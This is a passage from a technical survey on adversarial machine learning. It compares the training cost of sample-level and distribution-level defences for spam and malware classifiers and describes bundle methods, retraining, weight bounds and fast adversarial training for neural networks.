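Bai and colleagues derived the second expression, and their attack moves each sample in proportion to its sensitivity. The two expressions agree if all samples are equally sensitive. If half the samples have a sensitivity of 3 and the other half have a sensitivity of 1, the factors are 2 and 2.24. Training against order 2 therefore puts more emphasis on reducing the largest sensitivities.

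Training against a per-sample attacker is a form of regularisation for nonlinear classifiers too. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on the result that, with two classes, adversarial training can be written as ordinary training plus a penalty on the length of the decision boundary. This length is nonlocal, meaning that it accounts for the data within the attacker's reach of the boundary. Unlike the norm penalty of a linear SVM, the penalty therefore depends on where the samples are.

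### Assuming both attackers at once

Many sample-level methods already include some protection against a shared budget. The deletion-resistant SVM of Globerson and Roweis keeps the term $\tfrac12w^\top w$, so its attacker can delete $K$ features from each sample and also has, in effect, a small budget shared across samples.

A classifier trained on attacked versions of its training samples may still do badly on new samples, and this overfitting tends to be worse than in ordinary training. Staib and Jegelka show that, in principle, a larger ball can address this. If the true distribution is within $r_1$ of the training data, then training against a ball of radius $r_1+r_2$ also protects new samples against per-sample attacks of size $r_2$. But $r_1$ may need to be large, because the order-1 bounds that Selvi and colleagues cite shrink only like $n^{-1/d}$ with $n$ samples and $d$ features.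 With the 57 features of the public email collection, halving such a bound takes more than $10^{17}$ times as many emails.

Selvi and colleagues separate the two purposes in logistic regression. A per-sample cap $\alpha$ represents the attacker, and an order-1 ball of radius $\varepsilon$ represents the uncertainty about the true distribution. If labels cannot change, the objective is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\bigl(1+\exp(-m_i+\alpha\|w\|_*)\bigr)+\varepsilon\|w\|_*,$$

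with one norm inside the loss and one outside. (The two norms may differ, since the attacker and the ball can measure distance differently.) The problem is still convex. Selvi and colleagues also let the ball change labels at a finite cost, which adds one constraint per sample.

They argue that simply raising $\alpha$ would be a poor substitute. A ball of order $\infty$ has to be large enough to reach the most remote part of the true distribution, whereas a ball of order 1 only has to be large enough to cover the average movement. Raising $\alpha$ also doesn't account for uncertain labels.

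On ten public datasets, with per-sample attacks of known strength, the combined method had lower error than adversarial training alone, which had lower error than ordinary logistic regression. A version that also used synthetic data had the lowest error on every dataset. Selvi and colleagues trained on only 15% of each dataset, and protection against overfitting should help most when training data is scarce. They chose the radius $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation, so the improvement doesn't depend on the very large radii that the theory requires.

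Bai and colleagues formulate a similar combination for neural networks, with separate penalties for attacks of order 2 and order $\infty$. They leave training with it to future work because of the computation involved, and instead fine-tune networks that already resist per-sample attacks.

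## Why do sample-level constraints take more time and memory to train against?

Training against sample-level constraints takes more computation when no formula gives the worst change to each sample within its budget. The learner then has to search for that change and repeat the search whenever the classifier changes. If there is such a formula, a separate budget for every malicious sample adds almost nothing to the training time of a linear classifier. Russu attributes the heavy computation of sample-level methods to their level of detail, but detail alone can add very little.

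### Counting variables

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on $n=5{,}000$ emails, of which $m=2{,}500$ are spam, with $d=500$ words as features. An ordinary SVM has one weight per word, the constant $b$ and a loss variable for each email, which makes 5,501 variables. Each email adds two constraints, because its loss must be at least $1-y_if(x_i)$ and can't be negative.

Now let a spammer delete up to $K$ words from each spam email. The quadratic program of Globerson and Roweis adds a threshold for every spam email and a variable for every pair of a spam email and a word, 1,252,500 in all. The total rises to about 1.26 million variables, and the number of constraints rises from 10,000 to about 2.5 million. The value of $K$ affects neither number, because $K$ is only a coefficient in the program. (In the original model legitimate emails lose words too, which would double the addition.)

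Interior-point solvers, a common choice for quadratic programs, solve a system of linear equations in all the variables at each step toward the optimum. Globerson, Teo and colleagues write, in a chapter of the book edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, that the memory for one step grows with the square of $nd$ and the time with its cube. The deletion-resistant filter has 229 times as many variables as the ordinary SVM, so by this rule one step could take 12 million times as long. The full matrix of the equations would take 12.7 terabytes instead of 242 megabytes.

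A good solver avoids most of this, because nearly all the entries in that matrix are zero. Globerson and Roweis used a commercial solver and considered their program feasible for about 1,000 samples with 1,000 features, or roughly a million variables. The filter in the example is slightly larger. The program can also leave out the variables for words an email doesn't contain, because a spammer gains nothing by deleting them. If the average spam email contains 60 of the 500 words, only 150,000 of the 1.25 million pairs remain. Images don't allow this reduction when most of their pixels are nonzero. Teo and colleagues estimated that the program would have ten million variables for a standard collection of handwritten digits, and considered it impractical.

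### The same attacker without the large program

All the extra variables come from writing the attacker's problem into the learner's. A learner that solves the attacker's problem separately doesn't need them. It can find the worst deletions from an email by sorting the words, which takes time proportional to $d\log d$. With 500 words, that is about 4,500 comparisons per email and 11 million for all the spam, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

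Once the learner knows the worst deletions, it can treat them as fixed while it computes the gradient of the loss. This may look like a mistake, since new weights could lead the spammer to delete other words. But the spammer has already chosen the deletions that maximise the loss, so a very small change in the weights can't make a different choice much better. (If two choices tie, either of them gives a valid direction, called a subgradient.)

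The chapter by Globerson, Teo and colleagues combines sorting with a bundle method, which works as follows:

1. At the current weights, compute the total worst-case loss and its gradient. Together they define a plane that touches the loss at this point and, because the loss is convex, lies on or below it everywhere else.
2. Add the plane to those from earlier iterations. The highest plane at each point gives a lower bound on the loss there.
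3. Minimise $\tfrac12 w^\top w$ plus $C$ times this lower bound, which gives new weights.
4. Compare the minimum with the true objective. The minimum can't be above the best achievable value and the true objective can't be below it, so training can stop once the two are close.

The number of iterations needed grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the gap at which training stops. In practice, a few hundred were enough. The third step is still a quadratic program, but it has only one constraint per plane. After 300 iterations, the planes for the example filter consist of about 150,000 numbers. Apart from the sorting, time and memory per iteration grow no faster than $nd$.

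An ordinary SVM can use the same bundle method without the sorting. When both use this method, training an SVM to withstand deletion takes only slightly more computing resources than training an ordinary one, even though the assumption about the attacker is the same one that led to 1.25 million extra variables. Russu's complaint about memory therefore applies to one way of solving the problem.

When the list of possible changes is short, the learner can also skip the inner problem and add every altered version to the training data. Teo and colleagues tried both approaches on handwritten digits with 20 transformations, such as small shifts and rotations. Both made the classifier considerably more accurate than an ordinary SVM. Training only against the worst versions left about half as many support vectors, the training samples that a kernel SVM must keep and compare with every new input.

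### When the inner problem has no easy answer

The case that takes the least time and memory is a norm ball of radius $c$ around each malicious sample, where the worst change lowers the margin by $c\|w\|_*$. The learner computes the norm once and uses it for all 2,500 spam emails. This takes about 500 operations, compared with 2.5 million to score the training set once. The radius can differ between emails, since the learner only has to multiply the same norm by each email's radius.

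Costs begin to rise when the emails can no longer share the calculation. Suppose each email can move within an ellipsoid described by a matrix $\Sigma_i$, which lowers its margin by at most

$$\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_i w}.$$

If all emails share a matrix, the learner again needs only one calculation. If each spam email has its own, the matrices contain 313 million distinct numbers and take up 1.25 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, and the learner has to read all of them in every pass. Earlier researchers handled ellipsoids with second-order cone programs, which Teo and colleagues say limited them to very small datasets. Teo and colleagues instead turn the same task into an unconstrained convex problem.

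Many sample-specific limits don't need a matrix, such as those in the free-range attack of Zhou and colleagues. Finding the worst free-range attack takes about as long as scoring the email again, so the large quadratic program they used isn't strictly necessary here either.

Deletion is much harder to train against if some features count more than others toward the attacker's limit. In *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, Dekel and Shamir (2008) give each feature a value, which may represent its importance or the cost of obtaining it (for a medical test, say). The attacker can remove any set of features from a sample as long as their total value stays within a limit. Written out directly, the learner's problem has a constraint for every set the attacker could remove. If all values are equal and the attacker can remove ten of 500 features, each sample has more than $10^{20}$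 constraints.

Duality again reduces this to a program of manageable size, with a number of variables and constraints proportional to $nd$. The smaller program is exact if every value is 0 or 1, but only approximate otherwise, because sorting no longer finds the worst attack. Suppose a spammer has a budget of 10 for deletions. Deleting "free" uses 6 and lowers the score by 0.9, while deleting "pills" or "click" uses 5 each and lowers it by 0.7 each. "Free" gives the largest reduction per unit of budget, but deleting it leaves too little to delete another word. Deleting the other two lowers the score by 1.4. The approximate program lets the spammer delete "free" and four fifths of "pills", for a reduction of 1.46, so it slightly overestimates the threat.

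Dekel and Shamir prove that if no sample is longer than 1, the error in the training objective is at most $C/\gamma$, where $C$ is the largest weight allowed and $\gamma$ is the margin the classifier aims for. They still regard the size of the program as a shortcoming. As an alternative, they modify the Perceptron, an older algorithm that corrects the weights as it goes through the examples one at a time. The modified version uses far fewer computing resources, but it seemed less accurate in their experiments.

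Real constraints are often harder to handle than a separate penalty for each feature change. If hiding web addresses requires a decryption routine, as in the Android example, the effect of one change depends on the others, and a sorted list of features doesn't account for that. For malware, the defender may have to run the altered program to learn whether it still works. Suppose a training set contains 2,500 malicious programs and the defender tries 100 edits of each, running every copy for 30 seconds. One pass takes about 87 days of computing time, though the defender can spread it over many machines because each program is a separate problem. Later passes can reuse the working copies and only score them again, since whether a copy works doesn't depend on the classifier's weights. But the edit that best evades the updated classifier may be one the defender never tried.

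Russu's claim holds here. The main reason to choose a sample-level assumption is that it can include application-specific rules, but those rules tend to eliminate the formulas that save time and memory in training.

### Coarser assumptions that cost as much or more

A coarser assumption about the same attacker doesn't always reduce the computation, so precision isn't the cause of the extra time and memory. For example, Globerson and Roweis's other attacker has to delete the same $K$ words from every email. Sorting the words by their total contribution doesn't find the worst set, because removing a word may raise the loss on some emails and leave it at zero on others. Checking every set of ten words from a vocabulary of 500 would mean evaluating all the spam about $2.5\times10^{20}$ times.

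Distribution-level assumptions vary just as much. With 500 words, the minimax probability machine needs a mean of 500 numbers and a covariance matrix with 125,250 distinct entries for each class. That is about 126,000 numbers per class whether the company has 5,000 emails or 5 million, although the learner still has to read all the emails once to estimate them.

The covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of words, while the deletion program grows linearly. With 2,500 spam emails, one class's covariance matrix becomes as large as the deletion program at about 5,000 words. In the inbox experiment with 206,908 words, the matrix would have about 26 times as many distinct entries as there are email-word pairs in the training data. A defender could assume that words vary independently and keep only their variances, but would then lose all information about which words occur together.

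With Wasserstein sets, it is even clearer that the level of the assumption doesn't determine how much time and memory training takes. With the hinge loss and a norm as the distance, they reduce to a norm penalty, and training needs no inner problems. For a neural network, every sample still has its own inner problem. A defender who wants a particular radius also has to find the right penalty on movement, solving the inner problems again for each value tried. The distribution-level method then takes at least as long as the sample-level one.

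The table compares the formulations for the example filter. Only spam can change, except in the prediction game, where both classes can.

| Formulation | Level of the assumption | Main numbers to store, besides the emails | Inner problems per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | None | 5,501 ($n+d+1$) | 0 |
| Norm ball for each email | Sample | 5,502 (one more for the norm) | 0 |
| Deletion, as one quadratic program | Sample | 1,258,001 (adds $m(d+1)$) | 0 (all are in the program) |
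| Deletion, bundle method | Sample | About 150,000 after 300 iterations | 2,500 sorts |
| Nash prediction game | Sample | 2.5 million ($nd$) | 5,000, if the solver treats them separately |
| Adversarial training | Sample | Model and current batch of changes | 2,500 gradient searches |
| Mean and covariance of both classes | Distribution | 251,500 ($d^2+3d$) | 0 |
| Wasserstein set without a formula | Distribution | As for adversarial training, plus a price | 2,500 gradient searches |

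Demontis makes a broader claim than Russu, that sample-level and distribution-level secure methods both tend to be much more computationally demanding than ordinary ones. The Wasserstein row fits Demontis's claim better than Russu's, but the norm ball contradicts both.

Some distribution-level methods move computation from training to use, so comparing training times alone would leave out part of the work. Adversarial risk analysis, for example, requires considering the possible originals of each incoming sample, about 1.4 million in the earlier example with 76 binary features.

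### Neural networks

Each gradient step towards the worst change in adversarial training requires a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. With $K$ steps per search (here $K$ no longer counts deletions), each model update takes about $K+1$ of these forward-backward pairs instead of one. If ordinary training takes three hours, ten-step adversarial training takes about 33. If only malicious samples can change and they make up half of each batch, the average falls to six pairs per sample, and training takes 18 hours.

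The search adds little to memory use. The attacker in this game maximises the same loss that the learner minimises, so the learner can treat the final change as fixed, as it did with the deleted words, and doesn't have to store the steps that led to it. This is exact only if the search has found the worst change. A search of ten steps usually hasn't, but the method treats the change as fixed anyway.

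Memory becomes an issue if the learner keeps the changes from one pass through the data to the next, for example to start each search where the last one ended. CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers per image. One stored change per image, in 32-bit precision, therefore takes up

$$50{,}000\times3{,}072\times4\ \text{bytes}\approx 614\ \text{MB}.$$

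The changes to a batch of 128 images take up only 1.6 MB if the learner discards them after each update. Keeping all the changes to the 2,500 spam emails would take 5 MB.

### Running times of prediction games

When the attacker has goals other than maximising the learner's loss, training requires computing what both sides will do. Brückner and colleagues measured how long this takes for their Nash games, using between 50 and 3,200 training emails from a commercial provider.

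The attacker's variables in these games are the altered versions of all the training samples. The provider's collection has 541,713 features, so 3,200 emails would have needed 1.7 billion variables. Brückner and colleagues instead represented each email with as many coordinates as there were training emails, which reduced the number of variables to about 10 million. However, these coordinates can't easily express rules about individual words.

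One of the two solvers is an inexact line search, which turns the search for an equilibrium into a minimax problem. It usually needed only a few iterations, but each one involved solving several further optimisation problems, including some just to choose the step size. Training with it took up to 150 times as long as training the corresponding classifier without a defence.

The other solver, extragradient descent, avoids the nested problems. Both sides take a trial step along their own gradients. The solver computes new gradients at the point they reach, then returns to the starting point and uses the new gradients for the actual step. This prevents the two sides from endlessly circling each other. Each iteration takes little computation, but the solver often needed several thousand of them, and it too was slower than ordinary training. Neither solver was clearly faster.

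Brückner and colleagues ran both solvers until the squared change between iterations fell below $10^{-14}$. A spam filter hardly needs such accuracy, and a looser threshold would probably have reduced the times. The games' advantage over undefended classifiers was greatest for small and medium training sets and shrank as the number of emails grew, so the longest runs brought the least improvement. The factor of 150 supports Demontis's claim, but it compares a defended classifier with an undefended one, so it doesn't show whether a distribution-level game would have been faster.

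### Differentiating through the attack

In a Stackelberg game, the attacker responds to the finished classifier. If the attacker has its own objective, the learner can no longer treat the attack as fixed. Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, test their methods on a simple game that shows why. The learner chooses a single variable $w$ to minimise $7w+x'^2$, and the attacker then chooses $x'$ to minimise $3(x'-w)^2$. The attacker's best response is $x'=w$. If the learner treats $x'$ as fixed, its gradient is always 7, so it keeps lowering $w$ forever. When it accounts for the response, it minimises $7w+w^2$ and stops at $w=-3.5$.

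The learner therefore needs to know how the attack will change when the weights change. Naveiro and Ríos Insua simulate the attack with $T$ gradient steps of size $\eta$,

$$x'_t = x'_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla_{x'}\theta_A(w,x'_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta_A$ is the attacker's cost and $x'_t$ contains the altered versions of all the samples after $t$ steps. If $J_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of $x'_t$ with respect to the weights, the gradient of the learner's cost $\theta_L$ is

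$$\frac{d\theta_L}{dw}=\frac{\partial\theta_L}{\partial w}+J_T^\top\,\frac{\partial\theta_L}{\partial x'}.$$

They give two ways to compute the last term. The forward method updates $J_t$ alongside the attack:

$$J_t=(I-\eta H_t)\,J_{t-1}-\eta M_t.$$

Here $H_t$ contains the second derivatives of the attacker's cost with respect to the attack, and $M_t$ contains the mixed derivatives with respect to the attack and the weights, both evaluated at $x'_{t-1}$. In the simple game with $\eta=0.1$, $J_t$ goes from 0 to 0.6, 0.84 and 0.936 in the first three steps, then approaches the correct value of 1. Each step needs only the current attack and the current matrix, so the computer can overwrite the earlier ones.

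The backward method first runs the whole attack and stores every position. It then goes through the steps in reverse with a vector $\lambda_t$, which measures how strongly the learner's final cost depends on the attack at step $t$:

$$\lambda_T=\frac{\partial\theta_L}{\partial x'},\qquad \lambda_{t-1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,\lambda_t,\qquad J_T^\top\lambda_T=-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}M_t^\top\lambda_t.$$

The backward method is fast because multiplying a matrix of second derivatives by a single vector takes about as long as computing an ordinary gradient. However, $H_t$ and $M_t$ depend on where the attack was at step $t$, and the reverse pass starts at the last step, so the method uses more memory to store the whole path.

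Let $\tau$ be the time needed to evaluate the two costs once, $\sigma$ the memory for one position of the attack, and $q$ the number of attack variables. Naveiro and Ríos Insua give the following scaling:

| | Time for one gradient | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Backward | $T\tau$ | $T\sigma$ |
| Forward | $qT\tau$ | $\sigma$ |

The memory figure for the forward method omits the matrix $J_t$. This matrix has a row for every attack variable and a column for every weight, so it is larger than the stored path when the classifier has more weights than the attack has steps. For the spam filter, with 1.25 million attack variables and 100 steps, the path takes 500 MB in 32-bit precision and the matrix takes 2.5 GB. The forward method as described would then be worse in both time and memory.

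In Naveiro and Ríos Insua's main experiment, a wine producer predicts quality scores from eleven measurements, while a competitor alters the measurements to lower the scores. With 3,263 training wines, the attacker controls 35,893 variables. Training with the backward method took an average of 131.6 seconds on a laptop processor. (They list 350 weight updates but also report 2.66 seconds per update, and at that rate only about 50 updates would fit in the average time.) The prediction error stayed almost constant as the attack grew stronger, while an ordinary regression's error rose.

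They considered the forward method impractical here because its time grows with $q$. That estimate assumes computing the whole matrix $H_t$, but the method only needs the product of $H_t$ with the eleven columns of $J_{t-1}$. Computing this product takes about as long as computing eleven gradients, so the forward method would probably have been feasible. For the filter's 501 weights, the forward method would still be hundreds of times slower than the backward method, even with this shortcut.

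Naveiro and Ríos Insua mention that the learner can avoid storing the path by undoing the attack's steps one at a time, though this introduces some numerical error. With separate budgets, the learner can also save memory without that error. Because one email's attack doesn't affect another's, the learner can simulate the attacks on 100 spam emails, add up their contributions to the gradient, discard the paths and go on to the next 100. This reduces the stored path from 500 MB to 20 MB without adding gradient computations. A budget shared across all emails would rule this out unless the learner first fixed each email's share or a penalty on movement.

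## How can sample-level protection be trained more cheaply?

Most methods that shorten training do so by simplifying the attacker. Some treat similar samples as one attacker, or search less thoroughly for the most damaging change to each sample. Others leave the attacker out of training and limit the classifier's weights instead. How much protection remains depends mainly on how much the attacker's possible changes vary across malicious samples.

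### Fewer attackers and fewer attacks

A spammer who replaces "money" with "cash" changes two features but hardly changes the message. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, built a sample-level model that lets attackers make such swaps at little or no cost. Each spam email in the training set represents a separate spammer, who would send that email if there were no filter. The spammer sends the lowest-cost version that the filter accepts if its cost is within a budget, and otherwise sends the original. The learner moves first and has to anticipate all these responses.

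Written out in full, the learner's problem is far too large. Thirty zero-or-one features already allow more than a billion different emails, any of which could be a spammer's best choice. Li and Vorobeychik reduce both the number of spammers and the number of attacks:

1. Group the spam emails into 100 clusters, and let the average email of each cluster represent one spammer. Start with a short list of random attacks.
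2. Find the weights with the lowest loss, assuming that each spammer picks the lowest-cost attack on the list that gets past the filter and fits the budget.
3. For each spammer, search for the best attack on the new filter and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search finds nothing new.

Adding attacks only when they become relevant is a form of constraint generation. Step 2 is still a mixed-integer program (some variables must be whole numbers) because a spammer either picks an attack or doesn't. The program has a variable for every combination of a spammer, an attack and a feature. With the 1,586 spam emails in the training set from the Enron email collection, a filter with 30 features needs about 755 million of these variables if every spammer adds one attack in each of ten rounds. Using 100 clusters reduces this to 3 million, because clustering shortens both the list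 of spammers and the list of attacks.

In the experiments, 80 to 100 clusters were enough for a nearly optimal error rate, which saved a lot of time. On all three datasets, the resulting filter had a lower error rate under attack than both an ordinary SVM and Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg games.

Clustering replaces the limits on individual emails with an average, though. Suppose four of the 16 emails in a cluster contain "pills". Their average contains a quarter of the word, so the representative spammer's penalty for leaving it out is a quarter of the normal one. In reality, four spammers face the full penalty and the other twelve have nothing to delete. The cluster therefore describes what its members can do on average, which is a step towards a distribution-level assumption.

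The search in step 3 is also approximate. For a linear classifier on binary features, and without swaps, it finds an attack whose cost is at most twice the minimum. The program may therefore model a spammer as giving up when a lower-cost attack would have fit the budget.

### Retraining on successful attacks

Even with both reductions, the method could handle only 10 to 30 features, according to *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016). The paper's alternative needs no special optimisation program. It trains an ordinary classifier, finds the best attack from each malicious sample, adds the new attacks to the training data and repeats until no new attacks appear. This usually took 5 to 20 rounds.

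Let $N_i$ be the attacks that the method has collected for sample $i$. Apart from the regularisation term, the final classifier minimises

$$\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}\ell\bigl(-1,f(x_i)\bigr)+\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\ \sum_{x'\in\{x_i\}\cup N_i}\ell\bigl(+1,f(x')\bigr).$$

When the method stops, the best attack on the final classifier is already among the samples in the inner sum. Losses are never negative, so the inner sum is at least as large as the loss on that attack. The training loss is therefore an upper bound on the loss under attack.

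This bound can be loose. A spam email with 20 collected attacks counts 21 times, while a legitimate email counts once, which pushes the classifier towards flagging more mail. But Li and colleagues found that retraining never significantly reduced accuracy when there was no attack, and sometimes improved it. Discarding old attacks or giving them less weight would restore the balance between the classes, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

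For the example filter with 5,000 emails, half of them spam, each round adds at most 2,500 emails. If training time is proportional to the number of emails, five rounds take as long as 10 ordinary training runs, and 20 rounds take as long as 115. Li and colleagues also tried generating attacks only from cluster centres. With 100 clusters, 20 rounds would take as long as 24 ordinary runs. They report that clustering reduced running time while performance stayed fairly stable.

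On Enron data with 30 features, retraining did nearly as well as the mixed-integer program and took much less time. It also worked with 2,000 features, and with both linear classifiers and neural networks. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, stress that alternating between attacks and single gradient steps, as in adversarial training of neural networks, does not preserve the upper bound.

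The guarantee assumes that the search finds each sample's best attack. Li and colleagues use a simple local search that picks a feature at random, changes it if this helps the attacker, and stops when the improvements become small. Restarting from several random points makes a bad result less likely. If the search fails for 1% of samples, their formula gives a 95% probability that the bound for 2,500 spam emails is too low by at most about 39 misclassified emails. But a defender can only estimate the failure rate, because measuring it requires knowing the best attacks.

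Retraining can also use a model of how people behave. In an earlier experiment, people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter, and researchers fitted a model to their attempts. Training against this model made the filter much more robust to the real attempts. People were also far less successful than the automated attacks, so a defender who trains against the worst case may be adding more protection than most spammers make necessary.

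### Merging features instead of dropping them

Most sample-level methods need time and memory in proportion to $d$, so using fewer features reduces both, but Li and Vorobeychik found that it also helps the attacker. For example, a filter that has dropped "cash" as redundant can't detect when a spammer uses it instead of "money". Li and Vorobeychik ranked words by how differently spam and legitimate mail use them, then trained four kinds of classifier on between 5 and 1,000 of the highest-ranked words. The lowest error tended to require more words under attack than without one.

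Merging the two words into one feature avoids this problem. The feature records whether an email contains any word from a group of synonyms or similar spellings. Swapping words within the group then leaves the filter's input unchanged, so the learner doesn't have to simulate swaps and has fewer weights to train.

On the Enron emails, this simple method often beat the Stackelberg games. It did relatively poorly on the Ling-spam collection, where even an ordinary SVM had a fairly low error. Merging also discards information. If honest mail uses "money" and spam uses "cash", the classifier can no longer use that difference. The defender must also list the groups in advance, and a spammer can still delete words or add harmless ones.

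### Limits on the weights

A linear classifier can resist small changes without any simulated attacks if it doesn't rely too heavily on a few features. If an attacker changes $K$ zero-or-one features, the score falls by at most the sum of the $K$ largest absolute weights, and therefore by at most

$$K\max_j|w_j|.$$

The secure SVM of Demontis and colleagues limits this damage by adding one condition to the ordinary SVM problem:

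$$w_j^{\text{lb}}\le w_j\le w_j^{\text{ub}}\quad\text{for every feature } j.$$

After each ordinary gradient step, the learner moves any weight outside its bounds back to the nearest bound. With the 10,000 features used for Drebin, this adds a check of 10,000 weights to each step. The learner has no inner optimization problem to solve, and memory use doesn't grow with the number of samples times the number of features.

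Choosing the bounds takes longer. Demontis and colleagues tried three upper and three lower bounds with five-fold cross-validation, which means 45 training runs. They also simulated attacks on the validation data to measure security. These attacks are quick for a linear classifier. The training runs are independent, so a defender can do them in parallel.

The training set had 30,000 apps. Without an attack, the secure SVM detected only slightly less malware than the best classifier tested, which detected more than 96% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. An attacker who knew the weights needed fifteen changes to lower the secure SVM's detection rate to 60%, compared with two for the ordinary SVM. The paper calls this an improvement of about ten times, but fifteen divided by two is 7.5.

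The largest absolute weight averaged 0.5 in the secure SVM and about 2.5 in the ordinary one. This difference alone proves little, because halving every weight and the constant $b$ halves every score without changing any decision. The detection rates are better evidence that the secure SVM spreads its reliance over more features.

Cross-validation allowed the secure SVM larger positive weights than negative ones, so the best attack on it mostly removed suspicious features, while the best attack on the ordinary SVM mostly added harmless ones. Removing features is harder than adding them on Android, so the number of changes probably understates the improvement.

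When there was no attack, the best classifier was an average of 50 SVMs, each trained on 80% of the apps and half of the features. Averaging also spreads the weights, but less evenly. The largest weight was about 1, and the classifier was less secure under attack. Together, the 50 SVMs process about 20 times as much data as one SVM trained on all the apps and features.

The bounds on the weights could be set separately for each feature, using some domain knowledge. Since an attacker can add permissions but not remove the ones an app needs, a large positive weight on a needed permission is safe and a large negative one is dangerous. Demontis and colleagues used the same two bounds for all features, partly because it is hard to judge which features resist manipulation. Even separate bounds, like any penalty on the weights, couldn't express rules about a particular app.

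This loss of detail can matter. Li and Vorobeychik's mixed-integer program did significantly better than an SVM that penalises the largest absolute weight, though the test used the kind of attacker the program was designed for.

Evenly spread weights also have a drawback in use: few of them are zero, so the classifier has to extract and store more features. The research group in Cagliari proposed an octagonal norm as a compromise:

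$$(1-\rho)\,\|w\|_1+\rho\max_j|w_j|,\qquad 0\le\rho\le1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. (With two features, all the weights that have the same norm form an octagon.) The second term discourages reliance on a single feature, and the first pushes unnecessary weights to zero. Take $\rho=0.5$. One weight of 2 has a norm of 2, while four weights of 0.5 have a norm of 1.25, so the penalty favors spreading. Adding ten weights of 0.1 leaves the largest weight unchanged but raises the norm to 1.75, so the classifier will use those ten features only if they reduce the loss enough.

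The octagonal norm protects against an attacker who combines small changes to all features with large changes to a few, by the earlier equivalence between penalties and shared budgets. Russu and colleagues also matched the penalty to the attack in kernel machines, aiming to use no more computation than ordinary kernel machines.

### Enclosing the legitimate data

The defender can also avoid describing the attack. Biggio and colleagues built their one-and-a-half-class classifier on the assumption that malicious samples may appear anywhere in feature space. It combines a two-class SVM with two one-class SVMs, one trained on legitimate samples and the other on malicious samples. Each one-class SVM learns the region that contains most samples of its class. A final one-class SVM takes the three scores as input, learns which combinations are normal for legitimate samples, and flags the rest.

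In the one-dimensional example, an ordinary SVM puts the boundary at $-0.5$ and accepts every score below it, even $-40$, which no legitimate sample has had. A classifier that encloses the legitimate data accepts only scores between $-11$ and $-1$. An attacker who can lower each score by 2 gets 10% of malicious samples past this classifier, compared with 15% past the SVM. An attacker who can make much larger changes still has to produce a score in that range.

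Biggio and colleagues tested the combination on 5,000 emails with 500 word features and on 2,000 PDF files with 114 keyword counts, using half of each set for training. They measured the average detection rate at false-alarm rates up to 1%. Without an attack, the combination detected about as much spam as the two-class SVM and slightly less PDF malware. As the attacker made more changes, the two-class SVM's detection rate dropped sharply, while the combination's fell much more slowly. This was true whether the attacker knew the classifier exactly or had to train a substitute on a fifth as much data.

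The two-class part is essential. On spam, the one-class SVMs alone detected very little even without an attack, because it is hard to enclose the legitimate emails tightly with 500 features while allowing so few false alarms. On PDF files, though, they did better than the two-class SVM once the attacker had added enough keywords.

The method saves training time because it solves four ordinary SVM problems and simulates no attacks. But classifying a new email can take longer than with a linear filter, because the one-class SVMs use a Gaussian kernel. With 2,500 training emails and 500 features, comparing the email with their support vectors could take up to 1.25 million multiplications, while a linear filter needs 500. The method also gives no guarantee against a spammer who copies legitimate mail closely enough.

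### Fewer gradient steps for neural networks

When each search for an attack takes ten gradient steps, ten of every eleven forward-backward passes in adversarial training are used for the search. The backward pass that computes the input gradient can also compute the weight gradient in little additional time. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the input gradient until the search is finished. Free adversarial training processes the same batch several times in a row, for example eight, and updates both the input changes and the weights after each pass.

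Free training shows the network the same images eight times in a row, so if it makes an eighth as many passes through the data, the total number of weight updates stays the same. A network that takes three hours to train without a defence still takes about three hours, instead of 33 with ten-step searches. However, the attack gets only one step before the weights change again, so it is always slightly out of date. Repeating the images also makes the network's updates less varied.

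Single-step training still runs a separate search for each weight update but shortens it to one large step. Each update then needs two forward-backward pairs, and training takes six hours in total. This can work well if the loss is nearly linear over the range of changes the attacker can make, because the gradient at the starting point then leads to the worst change.

Training can also destroy this near-linearity. Suppose an attacker can raise one feature by any amount $t$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is

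$$\ell(t)=0.2+4t(1-t).$$

At $t=0$ the gradient is positive, so a single full step goes to $t=1$, where the loss is again 0.2 and the network appears to be safe. A search with steps of 0.1 finds $t=0.5$, where the loss is 1.2. Single-step training never evaluates that point, so the training loss provides no signal to correct it.

Neural networks can develop such curved losses suddenly, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against multi-step attacks can fall to almost zero while accuracy against the single-step attack remains high. A random starting point or a smaller step makes this less likely but doesn't always prevent it. Penalising differences between gradients at nearby points keeps the loss closer to linear but requires extra backward passes. Testing a few batches with a multi-step attack during training takes little time and at least reveals the collapse, so the defender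 can return to an earlier version of the network.

Longer searches can miss attacks too. PAD-SMA, a defence for Android malware detection, kept its accuracy above 83.45% against 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on the number of changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) introduced an attack for binary features that succeeded against PAD-SMA in 36.34% of cases with fewer than ten changes and in 94.56% without a limit. A training method that uses less compute and looks robust against the attack used in training therefore needs testing against a different, stronger one.

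Another way to shorten the search is to start from each sample's stored change. If the weights change slowly, one step per pass through the data can gradually build a strong attack. Storing the changes takes 614 MB of memory for CIFAR-10, as calculated earlier, and about 770 GB for the 1.28 million images of ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels. If training randomly shifts or flips the images, it must shift or flip the stored changes to match.

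### One change for many samples

The memory almost disappears if all the samples share one change. The learner's problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i\ell\bigl(y_i,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\bigr),$$

with the maximum outside the sum. Each batch provides a gradient for the weights and a gradient for the shared change, so one forward-backward pair can update both. A middle course is to keep one change for each class.

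The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. It assumes that ordinary training takes three hours and that every method makes the same number of weight updates.

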